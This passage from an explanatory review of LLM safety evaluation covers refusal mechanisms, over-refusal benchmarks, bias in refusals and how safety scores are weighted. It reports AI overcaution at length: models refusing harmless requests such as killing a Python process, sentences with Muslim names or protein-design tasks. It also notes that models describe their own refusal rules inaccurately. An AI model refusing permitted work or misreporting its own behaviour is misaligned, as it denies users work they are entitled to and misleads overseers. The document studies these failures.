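Harmful answers in different categories also appear to have a shared basis. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and found that harmful answers about different subjects, such as malware and hate speech, depend partly on the same components. Those components were largely separate from the ones the models used to recognise and explain harm. This is the best evidence here that sharing across categories isn't limited to the smallest models, though it concerns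 how models produce harmful answers, not how they learn to refuse.

### When refusal weakens

Because categories share so much, a change meant for one can also reduce refusal in others. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) found that when a model lost refusals in one area, the loss spread unevenly to others and tended to be greater in areas that the model represented similarly to the first. Similarity between categories may therefore help predict where both learned refusals and losses of refusal will spread.

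Further training on harmless data can also weaken refusal, though the effect varies between models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), 84 of 138 models gave harmful answers at least 10 percentage points more often after such training. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* that one guard model stopped refusing altogether, while another was only partly damaged.

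A developer who relaxes refusals in one category, for example to let a model answer more security questions, can't assume that the model's refusals in other categories are unchanged. The developer needs to retest the model in every category, including those absent from the new training data.

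## Which harmless requests get refused?

A model can also refuse harmless requests that share a subject or a word with harmful ones. One possible explanation is the counts in its training data.

### When a word predicts refusal

Suppose 200 prompts in a training set contain the word "phishing". In 190 of them, the user wants to deceive someone, and the target response is a refusal. In the other ten, the user asks something harmless, such as how to recognise a phishing email, and the target response is an answer. A model could fit all 200 examples by learning to refuse help with deception, but it could also fit 190 of them by refusing whenever the word appears.

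| Training set | "Phishing" prompts refused | "Phishing" prompts answered | How often the word alone gives the right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 190 | 10 | 95% |
| With 1,800 harmless prompts on other subjects | 190 | 10 | 95% |
| With 180 harmless prompts about phishing | 190 | 190 | 50% |

In the first two cases, only ten examples push the model away from the crude rule, compared with 190 in the third. A dataset can therefore contain many harmless prompts and still teach a model to avoid a subject.

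The added prompts also need to resemble the harmful ones. If they all begin with "how do I recognise", the model can learn that phrase instead, and will still refuse a security team that wants a practice email for its staff. HaloGuard addresses this with matched harmless examples.

Real models already know a good deal about intent from their original training, so they don't start from counts alone. Ordinary examples can also help more than the table implies, since they restored most of the harmless answers that Zong and colleagues' model had lost through safety training. Ordinary examples may reduce a model's general caution, while matched examples correct its reaction to a particular subject.

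### An early test

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first dedicated test of over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types, and 200 unsafe ones with similar wording. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running program) has a counterpart about killing a person. The table shows how often two models of the time fully refused prompts of some of the safe types.

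| Safe prompts | Example | Llama 2 with its original system prompt | Llama 2 without it | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe contexts | Building a weapon in Minecraft | 96% | 60% | 0% |
| Safe targets | Gutting a fish | 40% | 8% | 0% |
| Historical events | The Trail of Tears | 32% | 4% | 0% |
| Private details of fictional people | James Bond's social security number | 44% | 16% | 52% |
| All 250 | | 38% | 14% | 6.4% |

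Röttger and colleagues blamed "lexical overfitting", models' overreaction to certain words. This fits Llama 2, which usually identified a question as being about a video game and refused anyway. It fits GPT-4 less well, because GPT-4 answered nearly all the prompts that contained alarming words, and 15 of its 16 full refusals concerned privacy. It seems to have applied a rule about personal data to fictional people, so a harm category looks like a more likely cause of those refusals than a particular word.

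The two Llama 2 columns show the same trained model with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation. Removing the prompt cut full refusals by more than half, so training data can't explain all of the model's over-refusal.

### What counted as harmless in Anthropic's data

The Helpful and Harmless dataset, preference data that Anthropic collected in 2022, became a standard public resource. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited it in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, after researchers had used it to train more than 200 models. About 73% of the data concerns helpfulness, and the rest comes from red-teaming by crowdworkers.

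The audit first searched both parts for 50 terms that describe groups of people. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness part, while "old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpfulness part. This is the same kind of imbalance as in the phishing example, but it involves groups of people instead of a crime.

Chehbouni and colleagues then examined the replies that workers had preferred as less harmful. They read 400 conversations to draw up three labels, and applied the labels to a random 10% of the 42,000 conversations:

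- In 11.8%, the reply was acceptable, because the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request.
- In 44.5%, the reply was unhelpful. The model produced nonsense, repeated the question or failed to understand it.
- In 43.7%, the reply was harmful, and the worker had chosen it only because the alternative was worse.

A worker who has to choose between an insult and a meaningless string of symbols will sensibly choose the symbols, but a model trained on that choice learns to favor nonsense on sensitive subjects.

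These percentages depend on the auditors' judgement, and only one person labelled each conversation in the main sample. In a separate check on 400 conversations, a second round of labelling produced similar totals, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.50, which with those totals implies agreement on about 70% of the conversations. In one disputed case, a reply said that the Black Lives Matter movement should be less confrontational, and one annotator called the reply harmful while another called it acceptable. Disagreements largely cancelled out, so the overall shares are more reliable than any individual label.

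To find out what models learn from the data, the auditors took three small models that had not been through extensive safety training and trained three versions of each. They trained one version on the helpfulness data only, one on the full dataset, and one on a filtered dataset that excluded every example whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms. The filter removed about 4% of the examples. The table shows how often each version refused XSTest prompts.

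| Model | Prompts | Helpfulness data only | Full data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Safe | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Unsafe | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Safe | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Unsafe | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Safe | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| OPT 2.7B | Unsafe | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

The auditors also took 25 harmless nonsense questions from XSTest, such as why a certain group can't travel through time, and inserted each of the 50 terms into them. The GPT-2 model trained on the full data refused 92% of these questions when they mentioned African Americans and 88% when they mentioned Hispanic people, but 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Filtering lowered the refusal rate for almost every term.

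This is good evidence that the names of groups had become a cue for refusal, because the full and filtered datasets differed only in the examples that mentioned them. It's weaker evidence about how to fix the problem, because the filter also lowered refusals of unsafe prompts, by 12 percentage points for GPT-2, so part of the improvement came from models refusing less in general. The auditors say they didn't intend the filtered data as an improved version. They also didn't test the obvious alternative of keeping the harmful examples and adding harmless ones about the same groups.

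Some replies counted as over-refusals reflect a failure to understand the request rather than caution. The auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which models also use when they don't understand. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full data apologised and said it didn't understand the question. It had probably learned this from the many unhelpful replies that workers had preferred.

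BeaverTails, which reused many of Anthropic's prompts, may have a milder version of the problem. A classifier trained on the auditors' labels marked 19% of BeaverTails' harmless answers as unhelpful, though the classifier was only 79% accurate on unhelpful replies.

### A name can be enough

Removing the names of groups wouldn't remove every cue. Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024), in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, asked Llama 2 to complete harmless sentences that included a name associated with a group but never mentioned the group itself, such as "Mohammed got into the plane to". They varied the names in the same sentences, ran 1,792 prompts three times on each model, and labelled the results by hand.

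The smallest Llama 2 model refused 31% of the prompts with Muslim names and 2% of those with White American names. The largest refused 50% and 32%, respectively. The gap narrowed mainly because the largest model refused many more prompts with White American names.

Some refusals were themselves insulting. When the largest model was asked what Mohammed had signed the children up for, it refused, saying it would not promote violence, but when the name was John, it suggested an art class. An automatic toxicity classifier flagged none of the replies, because the refusals were polite. These models date from 2023, but swapping names would still be a useful test, since it can reveal unequal treatment in prompts that contain no sensitive word.

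### Recent results by group and subject

Unequal refusal of harmless prompts persisted in later models. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models, none close to today's leading systems. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in a set of statements about minority groups, including 11.5% of those about Latino people and 16.3% of those about Jewish people. When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, the related Llama-3-8B replied that it couldn't produce anything discriminatory.

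Some models avoided most of this over-refusal. On OR-Bench, a test of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8%. Both gave unsafe answers to fewer than 0.5% of toxic prompts, so at least on these tests, a model can refuse harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones.

Models also treat groups unequally when responding to requests that many policies would restrict. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that refusals of toxic prompts vary with the group they target. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) swapped the speaker and the target in requests for jokes. Four of five models refused more often when a skinny person joked about a fat one than the other way round, while Grok 4 showed no difference. Whether this is over-refusal depends on the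 policy. A developer might choose to be stricter about jokes aimed at people who face more prejudice, but a policy that ignores identity would require the same response to both requests.

Newer models differ widely in how often they refuse requests within a single technical subject. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions that differ only in the target. The target is an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or either a toxin or a protein from an organism under especially strict controls. Across 19 models tested in May 2026, overall refusal rates ranged from below 1% to about 95%.

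Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than its predecessors at telling dangerous and harmless versions of a task apart. The gap between its refusal rates for the most dangerous and the harmless targets shrank by 65%, with no improvement in catching the dangerous ones. This suggests it mostly began refusing more harmless tasks. But refusing the dangerous version isn't always right either, since a protein that binds to a toxin could be part of a treatment.

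Weidener and colleagues suspect that many refusals from Anthropic's models came from the company's service rather than the models, because 99.8% of them cited safety policy. Changing the system prompt also shifted these models' refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other companies. If a separate filter was responsible, retraining the models on matched examples would do little to help biologists who use them.

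### Repeating Wikipedia

Models refuse requests for ordinary information less often. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 subjects, mostly topics studied by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They added 20 subjects that are politically sensitive in China. They asked several models to repeat the pages every two weeks and ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation tool every week.

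| System | All pages refused or flagged | Sensitive Chinese topics refused or flagged | Other frequent subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | US political figures |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | Politics, religion, effects of technology |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 2.4% | 5.2% | Young people, criminal justice |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% | News media, Covid-19 |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | Political systems, protests |

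Nearly all of the difference between GPT-4.1's refusal rate and GPT-5's lower one comes from refusals that gave the text's length as the reason. These made up 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without them, the rates would be about 1.2% and 1.1%. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, though, since GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of pages that were longer than one it had refused for its length. The figures also leave out replies in which a model changed the text without saying that it was refusing.

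Violence accounted for 81.5% of the moderation tool's flags. The tool flagged a page that described the car crash in which Joe Biden's first wife and daughter died, although OpenAI describes neutral accounts of violence as acceptable in its description of the tool. GPT-5 sometimes cited other risks, such as defamation when it declined to repeat a page about the aftermath of the Harvey Weinstein allegations.

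Refusal rates also changed without any announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%. The researchers noted that Texas was debating a law on abortion medication at the time, but they had no evidence that it caused the change. Each percentage is based on few pages, and the increase for GPT-5 came from just two. When the researchers repeated some of the requests 100 times with GPT-4.1, it refused a page on the history of abortion every time and a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had not refused the second page during the regular monitoring. A single run can therefore miss over-refusal on borderline subjects.

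### Asking a model for its own rules

Models' answers about what they will refuse are unreliable. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to describe their policies for 45 harm categories from a version of SORRY-Bench. The questions covered when the model refuses, when it complies, and whether the framing of a request matters. Mittal then used another prompt, in a fresh conversation, to test what the model actually did.

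DeepSeek-V3.1, itself one of the four models tested, sorted the stated policies into absolute rules, rules with conditions, and rules that also depend on framing. It marked policies too vague to test as opaque. All four models had the same type of rule in only five categories, or 11%.

| Model | Categories with an absolute rule | Opaque categories | Consistency between rules and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
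| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0 | 0.25 |

Consistency is the average share of testable requests on which the model did what its rule predicted. The model o4-mini scored highest, but it often declined to describe its policy, and the score excludes the categories where it declined.

Every recorded violation came from the SORRY-Bench prompts, which Mittal treats as clearly harmful, but some of these prompts aren't harmful under most policies. DeepSeek's stated rule was to always refuse requests for religious persuasion, yet it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. The rule was at fault, because following it would have meant refusing a harmless request. A low consistency score can therefore mean that a model is less safe or more sensible than its stated rules.

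The audit lists refusal rates on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, from 30% for Llama to 100% for o4-mini. These rates are too uncertain to compare with other results, because the audit gives the size of the test as 1,319 prompts in one place and 1,974 in another, and counts blocks by the cloud provider's filter as refusals.

### Taxonomy, data or training method?

The remedy for over-refusal depends on its cause. If annotators used a taxonomy stricter than the policy the model should follow, the developer needs to change the definitions and relabel the data. If the labels are right but a subject appears almost only in refused examples, the developer needs to add harmless examples about it. If training rewards refusing any request that sounds risky, changing the reward, as in safe-completion training, may help more than new data.

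Only studies that change one of these and hold the others fixed can tell them apart.

| Study | What changed | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Chehbouni and colleagues, audit of Anthropic's data | Examples that mention groups of people | Mix of data |
| Zong and colleagues | Ordinary examples added to safety data | Mix of data |
| Yuan and colleagues | Refusal training or safe-completion training | Training method |
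| Röttger and colleagues, *XSTest* | System prompt | Instructions after training |

The audit of Anthropic's data also rules out a taxonomy as the cause of over-refusal in models trained on that data, because the workers who chose the preferred replies had no list of harms. An uneven mix of examples and poor preferred replies were enough to cause the over-refusal.

Comparisons between finished models can't separate the causes of refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal rates are more similar within a model family than between families, and concluded that training after the initial stage matters more than architecture. That is plausible, but successive Llama models may share a policy, much of their safety data and a training method, and the pattern doesn't show which of these is responsible. The Wikipedia results have the same limitation. DeepSeek's refusals on Chinese politics probably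 follow from Chinese regulation. If its policy forbids those subjects, the refusals aren't over-refusals under that policy, even if the pages are harmless.

None of these studies isolates the taxonomy's effect. Researchers could do so by labeling the same prompts under two taxonomies, training otherwise identical models on each set of labels, and comparing their answers to harmless requests that the two taxonomies classify differently, such as the practice phishing email.

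## What does a single safety score measure?

Developers and researchers often report the result of a safety test as one number, the share of requests that a model handled safely. That number depends on how many requests the test has in each category. In HarmBench, copyright makes up a quarter of the score, because 100 of the 400 text requests ask for protected lyrics or passages from books.

Suppose model A passes 30% of the copyright requests and 90% of the others, while model B passes 75% of both. Model A's score is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%, the same as model B's, but a bank that worries about phishing should prefer A and a music publisher should prefer B.

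### Choosing the weights

The tie depends on counting every request equally. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024), which introduced the test, sorts its text requests into three types by form, as well as into the seven content categories. The 200 standard requests are self-contained. The 100 contextual requests come with background material. One, for example, supplies a voter's profile for a personalised email alleging ballot stuffing. The 100 copyright requests are a separate group in both schemes.

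| How the score is averaged | Copyright's weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request counts equally | 25% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Seven content categories count equally | 14% | 81.4% | 75.0% |
| Three request types count equally | 33% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

When a safety score gives every category equal weight, the weight of each topic depends on how the taxonomy divides it. Splitting cybercrime into hacking and malware doubles its weight relative to the other categories, even if no requests are added. The granularity of a taxonomy can therefore change which model scores highest.

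Mazeika and colleagues published results that include a real reversal of this kind. The table gives the harm rates of two 2023 models when the researchers asked them directly, without a jailbreak. Lower rates are safer.

| Requests | Qwen 72B Chat | Baichuan 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.5% | 14.0% |
| Contextual | 30.0% | 45.0% |
| Copyright | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| All 400 | 18.3% | 18.8% |
| Three types weighted equally | 21.5% | 20.3% |
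| All except copyright | 15.7% | 24.3% |

Qwen is ahead by two requests out of 400. Weighting the three types equally puts Baichuan ahead, while leaving out copyright gives Qwen a lead of nearly nine percentage points.

### Why copyright is different

HarmBench uses a different standard for copyright. For other requests, a model fails if it clearly tries to help, even if, for example, the code it writes doesn't work. For copyright, it fails only if it reproduces the protected text, which a program checks by comparing digital fingerprints of short passages. Mazeika and colleagues chose this stricter standard because a failed attempt to recite a song is hard to tell apart from new lyrics inspired by it.

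A model can pass a copyright test because it doesn't remember the text. Koala 7B, a small model from 2023, reproduced none of the copyrighted texts when asked directly, even though it complied with 49.5% of the standard requests. In the Qwen family, the harm rate on copyright requests rose from 4% at 7 billion parameters to 10% at 14 billion and 26% at 72 billion, while the rate on standard requests stayed between 7% and 9.5%.

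Refusal still affects the copyright score, because a model that has memorized a song can decline to recite it. Llama 2 70B is about as large as the biggest Qwen model but had a harm rate of only 2%, though it may also have memorized fewer of the texts. The copyright score depends on both memorization and refusal, so a developer who sees only that score can't tell which one changed.

### Averages of several tests

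Leaderboards often average HarmBench with other tests. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), a public leaderboard, combines it with XSTest, SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic's red-team data and BBQ, a test of social bias. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed HELM Safety averages of 0.98 for GPT-5 and 0.84 for Grok-4. Their HarmBench scores were 0.98 and 0.40. The models differed by at most 0.08 on each of the other four tests, and HarmBench accounts for about four-fifths of the difference in their averages.

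A second leaderboard, HELM AIR, has four top-level risk categories. The Future of Life Institute listed these results from the same month:

| Category | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Content safety risks | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Societal risks | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.93 |

GPT-5's lead comes entirely from the first category. If that category's weight fell from 25% to below about 12%, with the other three splitting the rest equally, Claude would lead. A buyer who wants a chatbot for the public might reasonably care more about content safety, and would then choose the model with the lower average.

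### Hard requests or a different ability?

A low copyright score doesn't by itself prove that copyright requests measure something separate, because they might simply be harder. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, can help distinguish these explanations. It treats each model as a test-taker and each request as an item on the test. In a common version, the probability that model m passes item j is:

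P = σ(a_j × (θ_m − b_j))

Here θ_m is the model's ability, meaning its tendency to respond safely. The item's difficulty is b_j, and its discrimination, a_j, is how sharply it separates models of higher and lower ability. As before, σ turns any number into a probability. If an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of passing, and a model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance. With a discrimination of 0.5, the second model's chance would be only 62%.

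If copyright requests were only harder than other requests, the models that did best on the others would also tend to do best on copyright, and a single ability would predict both. If the models rank differently on the two groups, the formula needs a separate ability for copyright. Researchers can compare the two versions of the formula by fitting each to some of the results and testing which better predicts the rest.

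### An audit of HarmBench

Stewart, Botter and colleagues did this in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (October 2026), using HELM Safety's results for 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. They chose HarmBench, where models passed 67% of items on average, because the averages on HELM's other three tests of harmful requests were 92% to 94%, which left little variation to study.

Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page explains that HELM's version of the test puts each request to the model directly, whereas the original evaluation used 16 attack methods and its own classifier.

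Stewart and colleagues fitted each statistical model to 80% of the responses and tested its predictions on the other 20%, repeating this with five different splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions; lower scores are better. Predicting a 67% chance of passing for every response would score about 0.63.

| Statistical model | Fitted quantities | Held-out log-loss |
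|---|---|---|
| One ability, formula above | 877 | 0.470 |
| One ability, plus a minimum chance of passing each item | 1,275 | 0.322 |
| Three abilities, one per request type | 1,039 | 0.258 |
| Seven abilities, one per content category | 1,363 | 0.255 |

The fairest comparison for 0.258 is 0.322, the best log-loss for a single ability. The basic formula probably fitted badly, since a simpler version that gave every item the same discrimination scored 0.330. A log-loss of 0.322 is roughly equivalent to giving the actual result a 72% probability each time, and 0.258 to giving it 77%. The improvement is moderate, but it appeared in all five splits.

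Stewart and colleagues also grouped the items statistically, without using HarmBench's labels. With two to ten abilities, these versions scored between 0.282 and 0.287. They beat the single-ability version but not the label-based ones, probably because they required estimating far more quantities from only 81 models.

### Content or form?

HarmBench's seven content categories help predict which requests a model will pass, even though the test has no written rules for what belongs in each. But the three request types predict almost as well. The seven-category version fits four more abilities for each of the 81 models, 324 in total, and improves the log-loss by only 0.003, which is less than the typical variation between splits. The three types also score better on two standard measures that penalise extra complexity.

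Copyright accounts for much of the separation. The abilities for standard and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, while copyright correlates at 0.451 with standard requests and 0.603 with contextual ones. In the seven-category version, most correlations among the other six categories are between 0.65 and 0.85, but copyright's correlations with them range from 0.34 to 0.64.

Copyright contains the same 100 items in both schemes, so both versions could owe most of their success to separating it from everything else. Stewart and colleagues therefore removed copyright and compared a single ability with two, one for standard requests and one for contextual requests. Two abilities still did better in every split, but the gain was small, with an average log-loss of 0.278 compared with 0.293. They didn't repeat the test with the six remaining content categories, so it is unclear how much separating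 misinformation from cybercrime, for example, would help.

Most of HarmBench's content categories contain both standard requests and contextual ones, which include background documents. A score for cybercrime therefore averages over two kinds of request that models handle differently. In the original 2024 results, the average harm rate on direct requests was 23.9% for standard requests and 46.2% for contextual ones. A developer who uses the harm taxonomy to find a model's weak points might respond to a poor cybercrime score by collecting more cybercrime training examples, when the model needed practice with requests that include background documents.

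The audit's explanation that copyright scores depend mostly on what a model has memorized fits the original HarmBench results well. It is less certain for HELM's version, where two language models graded the answers, apparently without comparing them to the protected texts. These judges might fail a model for inventing lyrics, while the original test would have passed it.

### Differences between developers

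Stewart and colleagues also tested whether a model's developer affected its results on particular items. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, matching them by ability. If one ability determined every answer, two models with the same ability should have the same chance of passing an item, whichever company made them.

Thirteen items still showed a difference between the two companies when models were matched on overall ability, but only one did when models were matched separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability. A second statistical method gave a similar drop, from 17 items to two.

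A total score can produce such differences by itself. Suppose a model from one company does well on copyright and poorly on contextual requests, and a model from the other company does the opposite. If their totals are equal, a comparison based on total score treats them as equally able, and the gaps on individual items look unexplained. Matching models on their scores for each type of request removes these gaps.

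However, the drop doesn't prove that the companies' models behave alike. If one company trained its models to be especially strict about copyright, measuring copyright ability separately would account for that difference, and the test would no longer flag it. Matching by content category left two items flagged, both in cybercrime, which may reflect a real difference in policy or training.

### How far to trust the audit

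The 81 models include several generations from the same companies and, in a few cases, the same model with different reasoning settings, so they are not independent. Related models can share weaknesses because they share training data, which means the abilities may partly describe model families. The newest models date from November 2025, and the structure could be different in current systems.

The scores also depend on the judges and the pass mark. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording a judge's instructions could change the order of models in the middle of a ranking, though the safest and least safe models kept their places. Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it the top mark on a five-point scale, so an answer with a minor lapse counts the same as full compliance. A more lenient pass mark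 might produce a different pattern.

### Eight benchmarks and three factors

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the same theory to eight benchmarks and up to 192 models. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. They first estimated a single ability for each model on each benchmark. Then, using the 134 models with complete results, they looked for factors, which are shared tendencies that make scores on several benchmarks rise and fall together.

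| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, another test of harmful requests; OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three together explained 77%. Ability on HarmBench and ability on SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, although HarmBench has seven content categories and SORRY-Bench has 44. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

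An average of these benchmarks would therefore count refusal strictness several times and partly cancel it out with OR-Bench-Hard. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score makes the average more consistent, but only as a measure of strictness, so a model that refused everything would get the highest possible score.

The third factor is the least certain. "Contextual harm" isn't especially related to HarmBench's contextual requests, and AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests. AdvBench and Health-ORSC were also the only benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored by searching for particular phrases, so the factor could partly reflect the scoring method. They acknowledge that it's unclear from the data whether there are two factors or three.

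### One factor across tests, several within one

The two studies can look contradictory, since one places HarmBench on a single factor and the other finds several abilities inside it. Part of the explanation is the method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave each model one HarmBench ability before comparing benchmarks, so their main analysis couldn't reveal differences within HarmBench. (They also ran an analysis on individual items, which again found a broad refusal factor and rejected a single dimension for the whole collection.)

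They probably left out copyright too. Their HarmBench data contained 296 items, of which 196 were standard requests. The other 100 could be the 100 contextual requests, but they couldn't also include the 100 copyright requests.

Both results could be true, even with the same items. A correlation of 0.785 between standard and contextual abilities means they share about 62% of their variation. When researchers compare HarmBench with a test of truthfulness, the shared variation outweighs the rest, so HarmBench looks like a single measure of refusal. When they compare items within HarmBench, the other 38% becomes visible. Similarly, algebra and geometry scores are closely related, but a student can still be better at one than the other.

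### The case for keeping one score

A single score is easy to compare, and a company that reports one can't advertise only its best categories. The overall score also has less random error than the category scores. For HarmBench, its margin of error is about 4 percentage points at an 80% pass rate.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) also gives evidence that refusal is mostly one tendency. It reports results on MultiJail, which covers 18 harm categories in ten languages. The strongest factor was 7.37 times as large as the second, well above the paper's threshold of 3 for treating a test as one-dimensional. On XSafety, another multilingual test, the ratio was 3.31, which the paper calls borderline. However, the 61 configurations tested were 16 models run at different sampling settings, so many were near-duplicates. Their failure rates also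 ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%, and such large overall differences make a single factor easier to find.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) estimated a single ability for each model on each of six benchmarks, including HarmBench. Ranking the models by ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by their ordinary scores, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. This is good evidence that one ability can reproduce the total. It is only weak evidence that the total measures one thing, because an ability estimated from all of a model's answers would rank models much like their totals even if half the items tested refusal and half tested memory. Spagliardi and colleagues accept that safety may not be a single trait.

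An overall score can also hide a serious weakness in a model that is otherwise very safe. A model that fails eight of HarmBench's 400 requests scores 98%, but if all eight are among the 25 about harassment, it scores 68% in that category.

Replacing the total with category scores doesn't fully solve the problem. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared 13 models across several benchmarks. If category scores measured particular harms, results for the same harm on different benchmarks should agree more closely than results for different harms on the same benchmark. They did for only four of ten categories. The correlations are imprecise with 13 models, but a model's fraud score on one benchmark may still poorly predict its fraud score on another.

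The total is still useful for spotting large differences, such as the gap between GPT-5 and Grok-4. When two models are a few points apart, their order can easily depend on the weights, so a fair comparison needs the results behind the total. For HarmBench, this means at least separate scores for standard, contextual and copyright requests, and a separate test of over-refusal. If evaluators also publish the result for each request, as HELM does, a bank and a music publisher can each apply their own weights.

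## What happens when a guard model is tested on another taxonomy?

A guard model applies its own harm categories, even to data labelled under a different taxonomy. Developers use guards to filter training data, judge answers in safety tests, and screen conversations in products. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, explains in a guide made with NVIDIA that an input guard can stop an attack before it reaches the model, while an output guard can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request.

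If a developer's taxonomy includes fraud but the guard's doesn't, the guard can let through fraud that the developer's policy covers. If the guard filters the training data, a well-written phishing email can stay in as an example of a good answer. If the guard judges a safety test, a model that writes the email passes. If the guard screens outputs, the user receives the email.

Most studies score guards by F1, given here on a scale from 0 to 100 and calculated from recall (the share of harmful items flagged) and precision (the share of flags that are correct):

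F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

### Matching one list to another

To test a guard model on someone else's dataset, researchers often have to decide which of the guard's categories correspond to the dataset's. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Lost in Localization* for RabakBench, a test of 1,341 texts in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. RabakBench has six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and all other misconduct. Four of them have two levels of severity.

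RabakBench tested 13 guards and matched the categories of 11 to its own. Of the other two, WildGuard gives only an overall verdict, and gpt-oss-safeguard received RabakBench's taxonomy as its policy. The table shows some of the matches.

| Guard | Its category | RabakBench equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Unethical acts | Discriminatory statements, insults, and misconduct that is legal but socially unacceptable |
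| Llama Guard 3 | Defamation | Insults |
| ShieldGemma | Dangerous content | Misconduct, legal or illegal |
| Llama Guard 3 | Specialised advice | None |

When Qwen3Guard flags a text as an unethical act, the flag could correspond to any of three RabakBench categories, so it doesn't show whether the guard detected an insult or a discriminatory remark. Chua and colleagues left out Llama Guard's specialised advice category because RabakBench has no equivalent, so a good score on RabakBench is no evidence that Llama Guard handles medical or legal advice well.

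Even when each category is matched to only one in another taxonomy, the two can cover different content. Llama Guard 3 scored 68.6 on self-harm in Singlish but 1.3 on insults. Its nearest category to insults is defamation, which covers damage to someone's reputation, while RabakBench's examples of insults include telling someone that they sing badly. The low score mostly reflects this difference between the taxonomies. However, ShieldGemma also scored only 2.5 on insults, even though it has a harassment category.

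RabakBench also classifies abuse about a person's sexuality as insults, because its list of protected traits follows Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines. A guard that labels such abuse hate speech has correctly identified it as unsafe, even though the category doesn't match. Chua and colleagues therefore rely mainly on whether a guard labels text safe or unsafe. Averaged over the four languages, F1 ranged from 21.5 for Amazon's Bedrock guard to 82.3 for Qwen3Guard, with gpt-oss-safeguard at 81.7 and Llama Guard 3 at 51.4.

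Taxonomy explains only part of this range. WildGuard scored 78.9 on the Singlish texts and 2.3 on their Tamil translations, which had the same labels, so the cause must be the language. The test also puts some guards at a disadvantage, because about 22% of the texts came from an automated search for mistakes made by five guards, four of which were among the 13 tested.

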